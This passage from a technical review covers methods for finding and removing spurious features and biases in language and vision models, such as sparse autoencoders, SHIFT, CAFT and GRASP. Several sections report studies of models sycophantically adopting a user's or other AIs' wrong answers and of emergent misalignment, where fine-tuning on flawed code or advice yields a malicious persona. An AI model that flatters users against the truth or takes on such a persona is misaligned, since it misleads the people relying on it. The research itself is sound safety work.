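| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29 | 76.18 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
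| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19 | 69.48 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

General ability barely changed in two models and fell noticeably in Gemma-3 12B. In preliminary tests, setting the coordinates to zero worked for Mistral and Gemma-2 but left both Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest that the Gemma-3 models failed because their activations are unusually large. If so, zero may be far from the coordinates' normal range, as in the example with averages of 48 and 52.

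Karvonen and Marks attribute the shifts in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this doesn't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point gap by raising the lower group to the level of the higher one raises the average by 6 points, so closing both a race gap and a gender gap of that size this way would add 12 points. The edit probably also made the model less strict with everyone. With simple prompts, where there was little bias to correct, no model's interview rate moved by more than 1.8 points.

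### Readable directions that the model does not use

The hiring experiment could have failed even with accurate directions, because a model may encode a feature without using it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studied this in small transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. The models learned to continue sequences of nested brackets, such as "([{}])", with 20 to 40 types of bracket. To close a bracket correctly, a model must identify the most recent one that is still open.

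Probes could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth. They could also read the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure, though less accurately (0.35). But removing the depth direction did not lower the model's accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Removing two directions that encoded distance also had no effect, while removing two random directions lowered accuracy by 0.197 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing eight distance directions lowered accuracy by 0.015, compared with 0.485 for eight random directions.

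The model instead depended on a single attention link. In the second layer, each closing bracket put about 98% of its attention on the bracket it had to match. Masking that link lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for masking a random link. Masking the link from verb to subject also reduced accuracy to chance in most runs of a simple subject-verb agreement task.

The model may still use depth and distance despite these results. Sharma and colleagues fitted their probes to the output of the last block, after all the attention layers, so an edit there comes too late to change where the model attends. When they removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys of the second layer, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. Removing 8 to 32 of 64 dimensions, as that edit did, might disturb attention whatever they encode, but the large drop is consistent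 with the model using the information earlier. An engineer who removes a spurious direction and sees no change should therefore try earlier layers before concluding that the model doesn't use the feature.

### Replacing the whole state at one layer

An engineer who has no estimate of the direction can use activation patching to replace the entire stream at one layer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used this method in *When Truth Is Overridden* to study models that agree with a user's stated opinion. They added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, always naming a wrong answer. Seven models of similar size chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average.

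They applied Llama-3.1-8B's output matrix to the residual stream after each layer to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there. The user's answer became dominant at about layer 19. They then patched the layer where the output probabilities with and without the user's opinion differed most, which was layer 32 in Llama and layer 27 in Qwen2.5-7B. Patching the state from the run without the opinion into the run with it reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%. The reverse patch raised agreement on the question without the opinion to 47%.

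Layer 32 is Llama's last layer, so the state there contains the nearly finished answer along with any trace of the opinion. Copying that state can change the output without showing how the opinion took effect. The patch is also not a practical fix, because anyone who can run the question without the opinion can use that answer directly. Patching a single direction at about layer 19 would better test whether the opinion occupies a direction that an engineer could remove.

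Wang and colleagues also varied the user's claimed expertise across three levels, from beginner to expert, and agreement changed by at most 4.4 points within any model. They conclude that the models do not encode expertise, because the activations for the three levels overlap when plotted along the directions of greatest variation. But the levels could still be separable along a direction with little variation, which such a plot would not show. A probe could test whether the models encode expertise but do not use it.

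## Editing attention, MLP and residual stream together

A single bias can involve every part of a transformer. In the film-review experiment, MLP blocks probably retrieved information about the actor, attention heads carried it to the last token, and the residual stream connected the two. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) let an engineer edit all these parts at once, because they provide units that exist in each part and are narrow enough to remove without much damage.

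### Sparse autoencoders at each site

An SAE is a small network that approximates an activation vector $x$ by a sum of a few learned directions:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each unit vector $v_i$ is an SAE feature, and its coefficient $f_i(x)$, which is never negative, measures how active the feature is on this input. The vector $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. In the basic design, the coefficients are

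$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_E (x - b) + b_E\big)$$

and training chooses the directions, the matrix $W_E$ and the constants to minimise the average of

$$\|\varepsilon(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

over ordinary text. The first term rewards accuracy. The second penalises activity, so most coefficients are zero on any one input. Training uses no labels, so people have to work out afterwards what each SAE feature represents, usually by reading the texts on which it is most active.

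In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained separate SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Each SAE represents a 512-dimensional activation with 32,768 features. For the larger Gemma-2-2B, they used existing SAEs.

What an edit removes depends on where it is made. An SAE for attention outputs works on the sum of all heads in a layer, so one of its features may combine the output of several heads. Ablating that feature removes only what that layer's attention adds to it, while ablating a residual stream feature removes what all earlier components have written to that feature.

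The edit itself subtracts one term of the sum and keeps the rest, including the error:

$$x \rightarrow x - f_i(x)\, v_i$$

Feature ablation differs from projecting out $v_i$. Suppose a "female" feature has a coefficient of 3, a "nurse" feature has a coefficient of 5, and the inner product of their directions is 0.3. The activation's coordinate along the "female" direction is $3 + 5 \times 0.3 = 4.5$. Projection removes all 4.5, including the 1.5 that comes from "nurse", while feature ablation removes only the 3. Feature ablation changes nothing on text where the "female" feature is inactive.

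### SHIFT

Marks and colleagues used these features to build a debiasing method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They tested it on a linear layer on top of the language model, trained to predict profession from biographies in the Bias in Bios dataset. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could fit the labels perfectly using either gender or profession. The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

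SHIFT begins by ranking the SAE features at all sites by their estimated effect on the classifier's loss $m$. For a feature with activation $a$, the estimated effect of setting it to zero is

$$-a \cdot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m \,\Big|_{\alpha a}, \qquad \alpha \in \{0,\, 0.1,\, \dots,\, 0.9\}$$

Marks and colleagues estimated each feature's effect by attribution patching, with the gradient averaged over ten points between zero and the feature's actual value. They summed the effects over token positions, averaged them over biographies and kept the features above a threshold, which left 67 in Pythia and 46 in Gemma.

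Marks and colleagues then judged by hand whether each of these features was relevant to the task, based on the texts that activated it most and the words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant, including one that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women, and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear layer on the same biased training set, using activations from the edited model.

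The table gives accuracy in percent on the balanced test set. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Condition | Pythia profession | Pythia gender | Pythia worst group | Gemma profession | Gemma gender | Gemma worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random SAE features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
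| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| SAE features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

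SHIFT with retraining almost matched a classifier trained on balanced data, although it never used a label that separated gender from profession. In Gemma, the concept bottleneck, which classifies a biography only by its similarity to a list of chosen concepts, did better than SHIFT without retraining but worse than SHIFT with retraining.

In Gemma, the edit kept only three of the 46 influential features, so the original linear layer lost most of its usual inputs. Retraining the layer then raised profession accuracy from 76% to 95%, which shows that the edited model still represented profession clearly but the original layer used little of that information.

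Gender accuracy stayed close to 50% after SHIFT's classifier was retrained on biased data, whereas such retraining partly restored the bias when Belrose and colleagues refitted a profession classifier after LEACE. One reason may be that SHIFT removes gender at many points in the network, while that LEACE experiment edited only the final vector. The tasks also differ, because SHIFT's classifier only had to tell professors from nurses.

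Ablating 55 random SAE features is a weak control because most of the hundreds of thousands of features are inactive on any given text, so removing 55 of them should change almost nothing. Random features with similar activity on the biographies would make a better comparison.

### The same procedure with neurons

Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons, which they define as single coordinates of the same activations. Almost none of the neurons had a recognisable meaning, so nobody could judge which ones to ablate. They abandoned the attempt, so there is no accuracy figure for it.

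The nearest substitute is the row for neurons chosen with balanced labels. Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to find the neurons that most affected gender accuracy, then fixed 55 of them in Pythia and 43 in Gemma at their mean values. This gave the neuron edit an advantage, since SHIFT had no access to those labels. The edit still removed less than half of Pythia's reliance on gender. In Gemma, it slightly increased that reliance and lowered worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to 5.6%. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most important for gender were also useful for predicting profession.

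The comparison is good evidence that people can select SAE features, but not neurons, by meaning. It is weaker evidence that neurons are unsuitable for removing gender, because 55 neurons and 55 SAE features are not edits of equal size. In a separate experiment on subject-verb agreement, about 100 SAE units accounted for most of Pythia's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. In Gemma the figures were about 500 and 50,000. Some of the SAE units were whole error terms, which carry far more information than one neuron, but the gap is still large. Editing several thousand neurons might have removed much more of the gender bias, perhaps with more damage to profession accuracy.

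The row for SAE features chosen with balanced labels also shows a limit of ranking features by their individual effects. In Pythia, choosing features by human judgement gave the same profession accuracy as automatic selection and higher worst-group accuracy (76.0% compared with 62.9%), even though the automatic selection used labels that the people did not have.

### The spurious correlation removal score

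A task with a known spurious feature can also serve to compare SAEs. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic test, and Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, included it in a benchmark as spurious correlation removal. The score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

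Here the $A$ terms are the profession accuracies, on balanced data, of the biased classifier after ablation, the same classifier before ablation, and a classifier trained without the bias. A score of 1 is ideal, and a negative score means that the ablation made the classifier worse. Before retraining, the SHIFT results above score 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma. The neurons chosen with balanced labels score 0.44 for Pythia and −0.10 for Gemma.

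The benchmark edits one SAE at one site, whereas SHIFT edits many. It selects features automatically using gender labels, so it doesn't test whether a person could discover an unknown bias. An earlier version had a language model discard features that it could not interpret. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* reports a correlation of 0.81 between scores with and without this filter, so leaving it out changes the ranking of SAEs only moderately. The benchmark applies the classifier directly to the SAE's output, without running the rest of the language model. A high score therefore shows that the SAE separates gender from profession, but later layers might still recover gender by another route.

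Karvonen and colleagues used zero ablation because it is a stricter test than steering. Amplifying one gender feature can change a model's behaviour, but removing gender requires finding every feature that carries it.

In tests of more than 200 SAEs, usually with 20 features ablated, SAEs with more features scored worse for most designs, even when the number of ablated features also varied. Larger SAEs tend to split a broad feature into many specific ones. They can also absorb part of the broad feature into a specific one. If a "waitress" feature already implies "female", the general "female" feature may stay inactive on that word, because training penalizes two active features more than one. Ablating "female" would leave the gender information in "waitress" untouched.

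The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and specific features in nested groups. Its removal scores were the best in Gemma-2-2B and generally improved with size, although it reconstructed activations less accurately than several other designs. The advantage did not appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may represent professions and demographics too weakly for the test to work well.

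An SAE's training method can matter as well as its design. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that its training method improved the score at every level of sparsity in Pythia-160M. In Gemma-2-2B, standard training was slightly better when about 110 or fewer features were active at a time, and the new method was better above that.

### Features that read out well but remove badly

Most SAEs learn each layer separately, although much of what a layer contains has simply come from the layer before. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, tried to remove this duplication. They fit a linear prediction of each selected layer's activation from the previous selected layer, and train the SAE only on what the prediction misses:

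$$r_{m+1} = h_{m+1} - (A_m h_m + c_m)$$

Here $h_m$ is the residual stream at the $m$-th selected layer. In Pythia-1.4B, the resulting features were less redundant and easier to interpret. With 40 active features per layer, a classifier limited to five features identified labels such as a person's profession or a text's language with 87.9% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for ordinary SAEs.

The new features were nevertheless worse at removing spurious information. The table shows the mean removal score for SAEs at four layers. The shared budget allows ablating $n$ features in total, while the separate budget allows ablating $n$ in each layer.

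| Budget and kind of SAE | 40 active features per layer | 80 active | 160 active | 320 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, ordinary SAEs | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.011 |
| Shared budget, ReSAE | 0.032 | 0.002 | −0.022 | −0.007 |
| Separate budgets, ordinary SAEs | 0.028 | 0.007 | −0.013 | −0.043 |
| Separate budgets, ReSAE | −0.012 | −0.040 | −0.124 | −0.077 |

Ordinary SAEs scored higher in all eight comparisons. But even their best result closed only 4.5% of the gap to an unbiased classifier, so neither kind removed much of the bias. Ablating more features by giving each layer its own budget made the results worse for both.

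Poduval and colleagues suggest that ablating several layers of ReSAE features also removes information the task needs. One possible reason is that the model writes gender in an early layer and merely carries it forward, which leaves a later ReSAE little gender information to encode. Ablating the same number of features in every layer would then remove later features that mostly represent something else, such as profession. This explanation fits the results with separate budgets better than those with a shared budget, where the selection could leave out the later layers.

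### Graffiti and freight cars

This approach is hard to use on image models because an image has hundreds of tokens, and tracing attention among them produces circuits too large for a person to read. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) simplifies the task by placing SAEs only in the residual stream, at every layer. It averages each feature over the image's tokens and treats the network as a graph that links features in neighbouring layers.

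The importance of a link from feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ is approximately

$$I(u \rightarrow d) = \nabla_d m\; \nabla_u d\; (u - u')$$

where $m$ is the score of the predicted class and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$. The product combines how strongly $d$ affects the class, how strongly $u$ affects $d$, and how unusual $u$'s value is on this image. The method picks the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the layer before with the strongest links to those, and continues back to the start.

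Circuits of SAE features describe the model more faithfully than circuits of neurons do. Faithfulness is the share of the class score that remains when only the circuit is intact. With the same search and gradient corrections, it averaged 94.1% for SAE features and 61.4% for neurons in a standard vision transformer. In a blind test, raters also found SAE features easier to interpret than neurons in every layer.

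ImageNet's pictures of freight cars often contain graffiti. In the circuit for one such picture, the final "freight car" feature depended on three features in the previous layer, which responded to graffiti, containers and wheels. An editor can ablate the graffiti feature and keep the other two. The experiment repeated this for seven classes with known spurious features, using one picture per class to find the feature to ablate.

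| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| Spurious features ablated | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

The AUC measures how well the model's score separates pictures of the class from pictures that contain only the spurious feature, such as graffiti on a wall. Ablating one feature per class achieved about four fifths of the AUC improvement of SpuFix, an existing method that analyses all the training images of a class.

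Overall accuracy is a weak measure of side effects here, since seven classes make up only 0.7% of ImageNet. The AUC is more informative because it would fall if the edited model could no longer recognise freight cars. The experiment started from classes with documented biases, so it doesn't show how often a person would notice an unknown one. The SAEs cover only the residual stream, so the circuit doesn't show whether attention heads or MLP neurons wrote the graffiti feature.

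### Heads and neurons in one association

Measuring how much heads and neurons each contribute to a behaviour requires editing each kind alone and then both together. In *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, Floro and Benedetto (2026) did this for associations between cultures and their customs. In one prompt, the model chooses whether a festival should hire a Chinese presenter, a Caucasian American presenter or either one to speak on Feng Shui. The benchmark's correct answer is the Chinese presenter. Floro and Benedetto treat the association as a behaviour to understand, not a bias to remove, but the same measurements would apply to an unwanted stereotype.

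Floro and Benedetto found two or three heads in each model that link the identity to the custom. The head edit blocks these heads' attention from the related identity to the custom and leaves their other attention links intact. In each of the four chat models, it weakened the association more than any of 100 random sets of heads did. The neuron edit sets 20 or 40 MLP neurons to their means. They chose neurons whose outputs pointed towards the related identity on cultural questions but not on neutral ones.

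The table shows by how many percentage points each edit lowered the probability of the related identity when the choice was between the two identities. The second column gives the unedited model's preference above the 50% expected by chance.

| Model | Preference above chance | Heads alone | Neurons alone | Sum | Both together | Together ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23.9 | 8.2 | 7.9 | 16.1 | about 14.0 | 0.87 |
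| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.4 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 23.3 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 5.8 | about 5.3 | 0.92 |

Editing only the heads would have removed 14% to 34% of the preference. Also editing the neurons raised this to 23% to 59%, which means much of the association must depend on other components. In the fourth model, Gemma-2-9B, ablating neurons chosen this way did not significantly reduce the preference, so the contribution of each type of component also varies between models.

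The joint effect was slightly smaller than the sum of the separate effects in all three models, although in Mistral-7B the difference was only marginally significant. This may be because some of the neurons act on information that the heads deliver. The probability scale probably doesn't explain it, because for a typical Mistral-7B question, two edits with independent effects on the logits would together lower the probability by about 17 points, more than the sum of 16.

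The experiment is exploratory, and its head edit is more precise than its neuron edit. The head edit blocks one attention link, while the neuron edit removes everything the neurons compute. The experiment also had no random-neuron control. Still, in Llama, ablating 40 neurons that promoted the related identity lowered its probability by 3.2 points, and ablating 40 that suppressed it raised the probability by 2.9. Because these effects oppose each other, ablating a whole MLP block could hide both.

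### Attention and MLP blocks under social pressure

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) found a far more uneven division when they studied sycophancy towards other AI models in *Not Just RLHF*. They took 400 humanities questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer correctly and showed it each one with responses from three other models, all arguing for the same wrong answer. These responses lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 76 percentage points.

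Kumarappan and Mujoo then patched in activations from a run without the other models' responses. Replacing the residual stream at layer 12 had no effect. Replacing it at layer 14 recovered 29 points, at layer 16 it recovered 67, and from layer 18 onwards it recovered about 97% of the loss. The pressure had therefore taken effect by layer 18, well before layer 32, which Wang and colleagues patched in their study of user opinions.

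Patching attention and MLP outputs separately showed which of them mattered in these layers.

| Component patched | Layer 14 | Layer 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | +23.0 | +54.7 |
| MLP output | −1.7 | −1.2 |

At layer 16, patching the attention or MLP output alone lowered the probability of the correct answer, but replacing the whole residual stream raised it by 67 percentage points, so the improvement came from the layer's input. Mistral-7B also showed strong attention effects and almost no MLP effects.

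Editing attention in these layers is a reasonable first step. But the test covered MLP blocks only one at a time, and only at the position just before the answer. MLP blocks might still help interpret the other models' arguments at earlier tokens, or several blocks might matter only in combination.

Kumarappan and Mujoo also edited SAE features at layer 19, on 50 questions. They took features whose activity had changed most under pressure and fixed them at their average values from runs without pressure.

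| SAE features restored | Probability of the asserted wrong answer | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Features that pressure had strengthened | −2.3 | +0.3 |
| Features that pressure had weakened | −15.6 | +1.8 |
| Both | −21.9 | +3.5 |

Most of the effect came from restoring features that the pressure had weakened, many of which respond to humanities content. This is a problem for ablation, which can only take something away. If a spurious cue works by suppressing the core feature, there may be no feature at that layer whose removal corrects the answer. The engineer would have to restore the suppressed feature or edit the earlier heads that suppress it.

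The repair was also poor, because most of the probability removed from the asserted answer went to the other wrong answers. Passing the activations through the SAE without changing any features lowered the probability of the asserted answer by 9.4 points. The table excludes this effect, which SHIFT avoids by keeping the SAE's error term.

### Effects that do not add up

The connections between components determine how the joint effect of editing them compares with the sum of their separate effects. In each of the invented cases below, the total bias is 2, and editing both the heads and the neurons removes all of it.

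| Connection | Heads alone | Neurons alone | Both | Both ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons act only on what the heads deliver | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Heads and neurons contribute separately | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Either can produce the whole bias | 0 | 0 | 2 | No finite value |

When the neurons depend entirely on the heads, editing either the heads or the neurons is enough, and the engineer can choose the edit that harms the task less. When heads and neurons contribute separately, editing only one leaves the other's contribution in place. The ratios of 0.87 to 0.92 for cultural associations are close to the second case, so a better selection of heads could not have replaced the neuron edit unless it included heads that feed those neurons.

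The third case is the most misleading, since testing either kind of component alone suggests that kind has no role. The name-completion heads in GPT2-small are close to this case, because removing them together with their backups did almost twice the damage that their separate effects predicted. Heads and MLP blocks can also back each other up. An engineer who tests only the heads, finds no effect and rules them out will then find no effect from the neurons either. The joint search over heads and MLP blocks described earlier can avoid this error because it scores whole sets of components.

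Edits in different layers interact as well. Poduval and colleagues replaced the activations at four layers of Pythia-1.4B with their SAE reconstructions and compared the increase in loss with the sum for the four layers separately:

$$\mathrm{OI}(S) = \Delta_S - \sum_{\ell \in S} \Delta_{\{\ell\}}$$

Here $\Delta_S$ is the increase in loss from replacing all the layers in $S$. With ordinary SAEs, $\Delta_S$ was far smaller than the sum of the increases from replacing each layer alone, especially when few features were active. With ReSAE and at least 80 active features per layer, it was much closer to that sum. This made the effect of combined ReSAE edits easier to predict, but the edits removed less of the spurious information. Engineers still have to measure the bias and task performance separately.

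## Constraining the residual stream during training

Editing a trained bird classifier can remove the background features it learned, but it doesn't add features of the bird itself. This matters most when the background matches the type of bird in every training image. A network that has learned to detect water and trees then labels every training image correctly, so the loss falls almost to zero and little gradient remains for learning anything else. Removing the background features from this network leaves it with few useful features for classifying birds.

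Fine-tuning can also make the wanted behaviour depend on the unwanted feature. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) trained a small chat model on 7,049 conversations containing subtly wrong medical advice. The model learned to give such advice, as intended, but it also gave misaligned answers to 2.7% of unrelated questions, a side effect known as emergent misalignment. The spurious feature is a malicious persona, which is present in all the training examples although the task doesn't require it.

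Removing one direction from the finished model lowered the misaligned share to 0.3%, but the model's score for following the trained style on medical questions fell from 2.28 to 1.18 out of 5, and the model gave a proper answer to only 33% of them. Removing the same direction during fine-tuning lowered the misaligned share less, to 1.3%, but the style score rose to 2.85.

Methods that act during training can have either of the two aims described at the start. Erasure methods delete the feature from the activations at every training step. Reliance methods restrict the feature's influence on the output but leave it in the activations, which matters to anyone who still wants to detect it in the trained model.

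### Ablating a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, is an erasure method that Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). The engineer uses principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder to find candidate directions in the residual stream, then labels the ones that represent the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, every forward pass projects these directions out at the chosen layers. The model can't lower its loss by using them, so gradient descent does not strengthen its reliance on them. After fine-tuning, the model runs without the projection.

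Stopping the projection after fine-tuning limits what CAFT can fix. Fel and colleagues show that in a linear score, the weight along a projected-out direction receives no gradient and keeps its initial value. If the pretrained model already relied on the concept, that reliance returns as soon as the projection stops. CAFT is therefore better suited to preventing reliance that fine-tuning would create.

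The main test used a 32-billion-parameter coding model fine-tuned on programs with hidden security flaws. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report that 4.0% of its coherent answers to general questions were misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning. CAFT lowered this to 0.5% with principal components and to 2.4% with a sparse autoencoder.

A controlled experiment suggests that the choice of direction matters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises work by Drake and Eberstadt, who projected out a persona direction throughout low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only a small correction to each weight matrix. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6% and the model kept its coding skill, whereas with a random ablation of matched size the rate was 4.4%. When fine-tuning could change all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model, ablating the persona direction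 cut misalignment by just over half, from 21.4% to 9.8%.

When Drake and Eberstadt pushed activations away from the persona direction throughout full fine-tuning, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%. One likely reason is that training adjusts the weights to compensate for a constant push. Fel and colleagues show that the bias term of a linear score can cancel such a shift completely. When the push stops after training, the compensation remains and moves the model towards the persona.

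Changing the training data can also limit what fine-tuning adds to a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on one narrow subject shifts a model's activations even on the first few words of unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of this shift, but the model sometimes learned the intended material less well.

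### Finding the direction without labels

CAFT requires someone to know which concept to look for. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues designed a reliance method, GRASP, that finds the direction from the weights of an ordinary fine-tune instead. It has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model normally with low-rank corrections $\Delta W$ to its weight matrices.
2. For each matrix, compute the top singular vectors of $\Delta W$. The vector $q$ is the input direction that the correction reads most strongly, and $p$ is the output direction it writes.
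3. Discard the corrections and fine-tune again from the start, subtracting from each gradient $g$ its component along this pair:

$$g \rightarrow g - (p^\top g\, q)\; p\, q^\top$$

This keeps $p^\top W q$ close to its pretrained value, so the model retains its existing use of the direction but doesn't learn to use it more.

The method assumes that a persona pushes the weights the same way in every example, while a varied task pushes them in many different ways. Let $\alpha$ be the average strength of the persona's gradient, $\mu$ the average gradient of the task, and $r$ the number of directions over which the task spreads. With $p_S$ and $q_S$ as the persona's true directions, the guarantee for a large data set is approximately

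$$|p^\top p_S|\;|q^\top q_S| \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{2\,\|\mu\|}{\alpha\sqrt{r}}$$

If the task's gradient is half as strong as the persona's and spreads over 25 directions, the product is at least 0.8. If the task is narrow or the persona is weak, the bound guarantees nothing, but the algorithm still removes a direction, so the engineer has to check that it isn't one the task uses.

The table shows the results for insecure code, in percent. The trained task is writing flawed code, which the model did 39.9% of the time before fine-tuning. The gradient projection rows use GRASP's third stage with a direction from labelled answers.

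| Method | Passes through the data | Misaligned answers | Trained task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2 | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| CAFT, principal components | – | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | – | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction | 1 | 0.6 | 78.8 |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction | 2 | 3.3 | 93.6 |
| GRASP | 2 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP | 3 | 0.0 | 92.3 |

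GRASP removed all the measured misalignment but needed a third pass to perform nearly as well on the task as ordinary fine-tuning. With the labelled direction, misalignment returned in the second pass. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model representing the persona along new directions. The CAFT figures appear to come from the original CAFT paper, so differences in training may explain part of CAFT's disadvantage.

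On the medical data, GRASP lowered misalignment from 2.7% to 0.5% and left the style score unchanged at 2.28. A third experiment used 3,407 financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while with GRASP it rose only to 0.397.

The Reddit result is harder to interpret because the fine-tuning made the model's financial advice worse. The advice's score for substance fell from 1.69 to 0.77 with ordinary training and to 0.99 with GRASP. On both measures, GRASP's model falls between the pretrained model and the ordinary fine-tune, as would a model that had simply learned less from the posts. The top pair of singular vectors accounts for about 63% of the variance in the ordinary update, so blocking it could slow learning in general. A shorter run of ordinary training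 would be a useful control.

### Penalising a direction's influence

Fel and colleagues call their approach Mechanistic Shaping. For spurious features, it adds a penalty to the training loss for relying on a known direction. The method divides the network at a chosen layer into an encoder, which produces the activation $z$, and a readout, which turns $z$ into a score $s(z)$. Training then minimises

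$$\text{task loss} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nu(z, v)^2\big]$$

where $\nu$ measures how much the score depends on the coordinate along $v$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The paper tests seven versions of $\nu$, including these four:

| Penalty | Definition of $\nu$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient | $\langle \nabla s(z), v\rangle$ |
| Gradient × Input | $\langle \nabla s(z), v\rangle\,\langle z, v\rangle$ |
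| Noise | $s(z + \xi v) - s(z)$, with $\xi$ a random number |
| Shuffle | The change in $s$ when $z$ takes its coordinate along $v$ from another example |

Suppose the score is $3 \times \text{bird} + 2 \times \text{background}$ and the background coordinate is 1.5. The Gradient penalty is $2^2 = 4$, and the Gradient × Input penalty is $(2 \times 1.5)^2 = 9$. Training can lower either penalty by reducing the background weight. If bird and background always agree, a score of $5 \times \text{bird}$ fits the labels just as well and has zero penalty, so training with the penalty favors it.

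For a linear score on fixed activations, each of the seven penalties is zero only when the score ignores $v$. If one of the best solutions for the task also ignores $v$, every penalty selects such a solution, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The penalties are no longer equivalent when the encoder can change too, because they then affect $z$ differently.

### Waterbirds without counterexamples

The main test is the version of Waterbirds in which background and bird agree in all 2,066 training images. To find the background direction, Fel and colleagues pasted each of 64 birds onto both a water scene and a land scene, took the difference between the two activations, and averaged:

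$$\delta = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64}\big(z_i^{\text{water}} - z_i^{\text{land}}\big), \qquad v = \delta/\|\delta\|$$

Each bird appears on both sides of the subtraction, so its contribution largely cancels, and the estimate doesn't require knowing whether the bird is a waterbird. But the pairs add information the training set lacks, because they show which differences between pictures come from the background.

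The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for DINOv2, with the AUROC of a background probe fitted before training.

| Encoder | Layer of the penalty | Worst-group accuracy | Original background probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable | No penalty | 51.6 | – |
| Trainable | Last layer | 93 to 97.7 | Near 1.0 or near chance, depending on the penalty |
| Trainable | Layer 9 | 85.9 to 93.8 | 0.98 to 1.0 |
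| Frozen, linear readout | Last layer | Above 95 | Unchanged |

The gain over ordinary training is far too large to be due to chance. Differences between penalties are less certain, since each group has 128 test images and a five-point difference is about six images. At the last layer, the Gradient and Noise penalties kept the background readable, while the penalties that gave the highest accuracy made the original probe useless. At layer 9, the penalties beat erasure with projection, INLP or LEACE, and Shuffle did best.

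The choice of direction mattered more than the form of the penalty. With a frozen encoder and one fixed penalty strength, using the difference of means as the direction gave about 90% worst-group accuracy, while using the weights of a logistic probe fitted to the same images gave about 80%. The difference of means also worked better for removing a feature from a trained model.

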